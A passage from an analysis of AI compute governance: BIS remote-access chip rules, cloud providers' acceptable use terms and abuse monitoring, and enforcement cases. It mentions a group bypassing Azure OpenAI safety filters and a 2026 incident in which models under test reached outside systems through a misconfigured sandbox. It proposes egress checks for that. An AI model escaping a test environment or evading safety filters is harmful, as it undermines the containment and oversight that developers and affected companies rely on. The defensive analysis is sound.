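| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to the Chinese company | Share of computing power | TPP rented | Old rule, as BIS reads it | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 400 | 67% | 6.3 million | Applies | Not exceeded |
| 1,200 | 900 | 75% | 14.2 million | Applies | Exceeded |
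| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | Doesn't apply | Not exceeded |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Doesn't apply | Exceeded |

A small operator can therefore be far below the new threshold and still have a supplier that, on BIS's reading, has broken the law since 2023.

Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments contestable, and BIS's earlier guidance supports that view. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export rules, and repeated this in 2014. As recently as June 2026, Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reported that BIS's May guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using their chips. That assurance covered only activities consistent with export rules, so it doesn't strictly contradict the new claim.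 Still, an operator that read all three statements could reasonably have thought that renting out computing power was legal.

If such an operator self-reports as requested, it admits to something it may have good grounds to dispute, but if it stays silent, its file for the next chip order will probably reveal the customer anyway.

### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict remote access to chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. BIS's support for the bill makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had this power. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November 2026.

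BIS can counter that it is still regulating hardware. US export rules have long limited what foreign buyers may do with certain goods, and the new rule describes its data centre control as "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This argument seems strongest when a seller exports new chips, because BIS can attach conditions to the export. It seems weakest when an operator that lawfully bought its chips years ago accepts a new customer, because only data is transferred. If a court rejected the argument only in the second case, sellers would still have to collect KYC information before each sale.

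Morrison Foerster says BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and expects the threshold and the way of adding up linked sites to be key issues for industry. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives 18 January, which is the sixtieth day but also a US public holiday. The rule applies while BIS considers the comments. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, mentions no changes.

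### Malaysia's approach

Other governments are under pressure to act because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. On 24 November, CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that Malaysia was advising data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed.

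Operators have no legal duty to follow this advice, which is much less demanding than the US rule. An operator can check its customers against seven names in a few minutes. But a blacklisted company could rent through a new company with a different name, and the operator would discover this only by checking who owns the new company.

Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres will have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures could expose smuggling. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a site that has imported 950 such servers should use nearly 10 megawatts when busy. If it uses only 2 megawatts, most of the servers are probably idle or somewhere else. But the figures wouldn't reveal remote access, because a server draws the same power whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Shanghai.

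## What safety terms do compute providers set, and how do they check them?

The November rule requires chip sellers and data centres to ask who owns a customer, but it mostly leaves what customers do with the chips to the provider's contract. Small customers accept standard terms, and some large ones negotiate. Google Cloud's terms of service (2025) take effect when the customer clicks to accept them, and they exempt customers that have signed a separate contract. CoreWeave signed such a contract with Meta and filed a redacted copy with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its exhibits include an acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a provider bans, so these bans apply even to a customer as large as Meta.

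### What customers may not do

The general lists are short, and some are old. AWS's policy, last updated on 1 July 2021, bans illegal or fraudulent activity, violating other people's rights, inciting violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computer systems, and spam, but doesn't mention AI. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) dates from September of that year. Its list isn't exhaustive, so CoreWeave may also act against uses the list doesn't describe.

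Google Cloud's current policy is undated, but it replaced a version last modified on 9 February (Google Cloud, 2026). It also bans explicit images of people made without their consent, and testing the service to evade its filters. Microsoft's Product Terms, which it revises often, ban extracting the weights of its AI models. They also ban uses in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, unless the customer has designed its application to stay reasonably safe when the service fails.

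Microsoft sets far more detailed terms for its AI services. Version 2.0 of its code of conduct, dated 1 April 2025, bans facial recognition for US police departments, inferring people's emotions from their faces or voices, and tracking people without their valid consent. It also requires customers to test their applications continuously, keep them under human oversight and look for fraud when users open accounts.

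A customer that rents plain machines from Microsoft and runs its own model on them isn't using a Microsoft AI service, so presumably only the short general list of terms applies to it. The detailed terms would then cover customers whose requests Microsoft can see, but not those who could train a powerful model without Microsoft seeing it.

| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
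| Date of the terms | Policy: July 2021 | Terms: October 2025; policy: after February 2026 | Product Terms: 2026 copy, undated; AI code: April 2025 | Policy: September 2021 |
| Banned uses | Crime, incitement, child abuse, attacks, spam | Similar, plus evading filters and explicit images without consent | Illegal use, attacks, spam, copying model weights; long extra list for AI services | Open list |
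| End users and resellers | Customer must suspend end users it learns are in breach | Policy binds resellers too; customers that mainly host others' content must handle complaints | Bans also cover anyone who gets access through the customer | Customer answers for anyone using its account, even without permission |
| Investigation and information | May investigate; customer must help remedy violations | May review the customer's applications and data | May run automated classifiers on AI services | Customer must declare if privacy law requires a data agreement |
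| Response to a violation | Two business days to remove prohibited content, then removal or suspension | 24 hours to correct it, or immediate suspension | Reasonable notice, or immediate suspension | May take remedial action |

Factory buyers usually write a right to inspect into their contracts, and the closest equivalent is Google Cloud's right to review customer data. But a provider may choose not to review that data, as Microsoft did in the Israeli ministry's case. Google also promises to use customer data only as its data processing agreement allows.

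AWS may also weigh a customer's "ability and willingness" to comply, including its own processes for finding banned content. Akamai (2026), another cloud company, has nearly the same clause. Similarly, a factory auditor may check whether there is a working safety committee as well as whether the exits are open that day. This approach rewards customers that police their own users, but also those that merely write good policies, a weakness Burnat and Davidson call proxy compliance.

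One of Microsoft's terms works like a bonus for passing an audit. The company promises to defend customers against copyright claims over what its AI services produce, unless the customer disabled or evaded the content filters while producing the material. If a customer faces a 1% chance a year of a claim that would cost it $2 million, the promise is worth about $20,000 a year, which the customer loses by evading the filters. Microsoft has to check the customer's conduct only when a claim arrives, much as Townsend's lender inspects only the borrowers who say they can't pay.

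### Does a warning deter anyone?

Google Cloud normally asks a customer to correct a violation and waits 24 hours before suspending the service. Read literally, though, its terms let it suspend immediately if the customer breaches its list of restrictions, which includes a ban on violating the acceptable use policy. Microsoft gives reasonable notice unless it believes it must act immediately, and promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary.

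A warning protects honest customers, including those whose accounts someone has stolen. It does little to deter a deliberate violator, which can stop when the warning comes and keep what it has earned. Even suspension costs a violator only the price of starting again under another name. The banned use pays if

daily gain × days undetected > cost of losing the account

Suppose a fraud earns $500 a day and a new account costs $1,000 to set up. If the provider takes 30 days to notice, the violator earns $15,000. The provider would have to notice within two days to make the fraud unprofitable. If opening an account required company papers that cost $20,000 to fake, 40 days would be soon enough. An identity check therefore gives the provider more time to catch violations, even though it doesn't show what the customer does with the account.

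Google also forbids customers from creating several accounts that act as one to avoid fees or get around its usage limits. The clause protects revenue, but a provider could use such a clause against a customer that splits a large job across accounts to stay below a threshold.

Providers rewrite these clauses often. Google Cloud's log lists four revisions of the main terms between February and June 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists another on 3 September, but it is a machine-written summary and so weak evidence for the exact wording. According to the record, Google may now end a contract immediately if it decides that the customer can't fix a serious breach, where it previously allowed 30 days. It may also charge a full month's fees to customers that act dishonestly or evade usage limits. That would be a small financial penalty for a provider to use when it has no payment to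 withhold, though it seems aimed more at unpaid fees than at harm.

### How the checks grow with the stakes

Providers don't check every customer equally. The steps below resemble those a buyer takes with a factory.

| Stage | What the provider does | Closest step in supplier auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Has the customer accept the terms online | Having the supplier sign a code of conduct |
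| Ordering thousands of chips | Handles the request through sales staff and often negotiates a contract | Auditing a factory before the first order |
| Using a sensitive feature | Requires registration and approval | Requiring a certificate for a dangerous process |
| Everyday use of AI models | Scans requests automatically and has staff review some | Monitoring between visits |
| Suspected violation | Asks, warns, then suspends | Corrective action, then termination |

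Providers require little from customers at the first stage. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, its acceptable use policy takes effect when the customer creates an account. Google requires customers of Workspace, its office software, to show that they control an email address or web domain, which proves very little about who they are. Google may also bill a customer more often if an account looks fraudulent.

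The standard terms don't describe how a provider reviews a large order. Egan and Heim expect the sales team to handle such orders. The team can ask what the chips are for, but it also wants to make the sale.

**Special approval** applies to features that Microsoft considers open to abuse, which it calls Limited Access services. An earlier policy, Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, required every customer of that service to register and get approval. Microsoft now requires approval only for particular services and settings, including weaker content filters and reduced abuse monitoring. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that Microsoft added guardrails for high-risk content to the list in April 2026. In June, the company added a product named Microsoft Discovery without explaining why it needed approval.

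According to SAMexpert, customers qualify to switch off monitoring if a Microsoft account team manages them. An account team knows its customer, but it also has a reason to keep that customer happy, and a large customer isn't necessarily a careful one. If monitoring would catch 60% of misuse, a review that lets customers switch it off has to turn away 60% of would-be misusers to do as well. Because the review happens up front, it can't catch a customer whose misuse starts a year later.

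Abuse monitoring covers AI models that the provider runs itself. Google added it to its main terms in October 2024. Automated classifiers scan requests and flag suspicious ones. Google may then store a customer's requests for up to 30 days, and authorised staff may read the flagged ones and ask the customer to explain, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. *Beyond Training* gives 60 or 90 days for Google, but that may refer to a different service or policy. Customers can ask for an exemption. Microsoft has similar terms for AI features it is still testing, which let staff review data that its automated systems flag.

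Two-stage monitoring saves money, as random record checks did in the factory example, because only some cases get expensive human review. A cheap automated test covers everyone and selects those cases. Factories have no equivalent of this test because they have no automated way to check every fire exit.

### When a cloud company sells someone else's model

Cloud companies also resell AI models that other firms developed. A customer using xAI's Grok model on Microsoft's Foundry platform agrees to both Microsoft's terms and xAI's acceptable use policy. The customer signs only with Microsoft, but Microsoft names xAI as a "third-party beneficiary", which lets xAI enforce its terms against the customer directly. It is as if a clothing brand could sue a dye works over the dye works' contract with a sewing factory.

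| Developer | Added terms for customers on Foundry | Named as able to enforce them directly? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | xAI's own acceptable use policy | Yes |
| Meta | No military, espionage or weapons uses; Meta's permission needed above 700 million monthly users | Yes |
| Black Forest Labs | Customers must monitor end users and cut off violators | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No reselling the model as a product by itself without consent | No |

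Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, sets the strictest flow-down terms of the four. A customer that builds one of its models into an app must bind the app's users to equally protective rules. The customer must cut off a user immediately if it learns of a violation or if Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects one. It must also carry out reasonable monitoring of users, because otherwise it would have an incentive not to look for violations. If the customer breaks any of these terms, its licence ends automatically.

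The powers to set rules, watch and cut off therefore lie with different companies:

- The developer writes extra rules and may be able to sue.
- Microsoft can scan requests and can limit or end the customer's access.
- The customer watches its own users and can shut them out.

The developer has the most at stake if its model causes a scandal, but it depends on Microsoft to notice misuse. Any duty on Microsoft to report misuse to the developer would be in their contract, so the customer terms wouldn't show it. If neither firm shares what it finds, a customer banned from the developer's own service could try the same model through Microsoft's cloud.

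Some models in Foundry's catalogue aren't sold by Microsoft and come with their developers' own licences. SAMexpert reports that a June 2026 update extended Microsoft's code of conduct to these models, so customers can lose the service for breaking the code whichever model they use. The update also moved the developers' extra terms to a web page that Microsoft can change without listing the change in its monthly log. This makes the terms less effective for safety, because customers may break new rules they haven't noticed.

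Developers also restrict who may buy. On Foundry, Meta bars companies based in the European Union from using Llama models that handle images as well as text, though people using products built on these models are exempt. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse to sell to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it doesn't sell, such as China.

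An ownership rule covers subsidiaries abroad, which a rule based only on the customer's address would miss. Buyers can still get around it, since a company with a 49% Chinese shareholder passes. When the developer sells through a cloud company, the cloud company normally has the customer's details, so enforcing the rule depends on the cloud company's checks. The developer could ask to recheck a sample of the cloud company's files, just as a brand that relies on a factory to audit its dye works has to visit some of them itself.

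### Enforcement on record

A few cases are well documented besides the Azure one, in which Microsoft cut off some services to the Israeli ministry in September 2025. In January 2021 AWS suspended Parler, a social network, days after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS told Parler that it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence over several weeks, and that Parler had no effective process for removing them. Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service.

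Parler came back online with another host in mid-February, after about five weeks offline. This was a heavy loss for a social network at the height of public attention. A firm that only needed to run calculations could have coped with the interruption much more easily.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that it accused of using customers' stolen credentials to enter its Azure OpenAI service, bypass the safety filters and sell the access to others. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group used. CoreWeave's rule that customers answer for unauthorised use can be harsh in such cases, because the customers aren't the ones breaking the terms. The rule gives customers a reason to guard their credentials, but penalising them can't deter the thieves.

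Each violation came to light in a way that fits what the provider could see. Journalists uncovered the Israeli ministry's use of Azure storage, where Microsoft didn't read the files. Parler's posts were public. Microsoft itself detected the stolen credentials, on an AI service where it could examine how accounts were behaving. These are only the cases that reached the news or a court, and providers may close many other accounts quietly.

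### What the providers don't publish

Almost every enforcement clause in these terms gives the provider a right to act, but none requires it to. Providers "may" investigate, run classifiers and suspend service. Without a commitment like the one that deterred the factory, customers have to guess how closely a provider checks, and outsiders can't work out its audit intensity.

The missing figures include how many accounts a provider investigates, how many customers it turns away, and how often it's wrong. Some would be easy to publish. If a provider reported suspending 1,000 accounts in a year and restoring 200 on appeal, at least 20% of its suspensions would have been mistakes by its own later judgement. The true share could be higher, since some wrongly suspended customers would switch to a rival instead of appealing.

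The number of violations a provider misses is harder to find, because nobody reports them. The provider could hire an outside firm to open 100 test accounts and use them for harmless imitations of banned uses. If the provider noticed 35 of the accounts, its detection rate for such uses would be about 35%. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, the provider's reviewers shouldn't know which accounts are tests, or the measured rate will be too high.

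Providers can justify keeping their detection criteria private, because a violator that knows what sets off the classifiers can stay just below the trigger, much as a factory can prepare for an announced visit. Publishing how many customers they check and how often they make mistakes gives away much less.

### When the AI developer is the buyer

AI developers also depend on contractors, which gives them the same problem as factory buyers. Before releasing a model, developers test what it can do, including whether it can break into computers, so they need a sealed test environment. In 2026, a contractor misconfigured the test environment, and the AI models under test reached the systems of outside companies. Those companies were not party to the contract and had no way to check it.

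To judge such an incident, we need to know what the developer required and what it checked. A contract could require the contractor to block every connection to the internet, report faults within hours and let the developer inspect the set-up. If the contract had no such terms, the developer failed to ask for them. If the terms were there but nobody tested the connection, the developer was relying only on the contractor's signed promise, much as a cloud provider does when a customer clicks "accept".

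The developer is better placed to enforce safety terms than a brand that buys shirts. It pays the contractor, so it can hold back a final instalment until it has reviewed the tests. It may also be able to read a log of everything its own model did, while a clothing brand has no record of who locked a factory door at night. Penalties probably matter less for a wrong setting than for a deliberate violation, because the contractor gains only the time it saved by not checking. The simplest remedy is to automate that check.

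An annual audit of the contractor would catch few test environments left open to the internet, because staff can change the settings before every test. Suppose a contractor prepares 200 environments a year and leaves 2% of them, or four, open by mistake. Before each test, the developer could run a small program that tries to reach an outside address and stops the test if it succeeds. If the program catches 95% of the mistakes, it would miss about one open environment every five years. The developer could catch some of those by watching the traffic during tests and cutting the connection if anything leaves.

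Changes a developer makes after an incident, such as a stricter clause or a new contractor, likewise lower the risk only if someone tests the seal. The developer shouldn't leave that test to the contractor alone, since a team that has misunderstood a setting may well misread the result of its own check.
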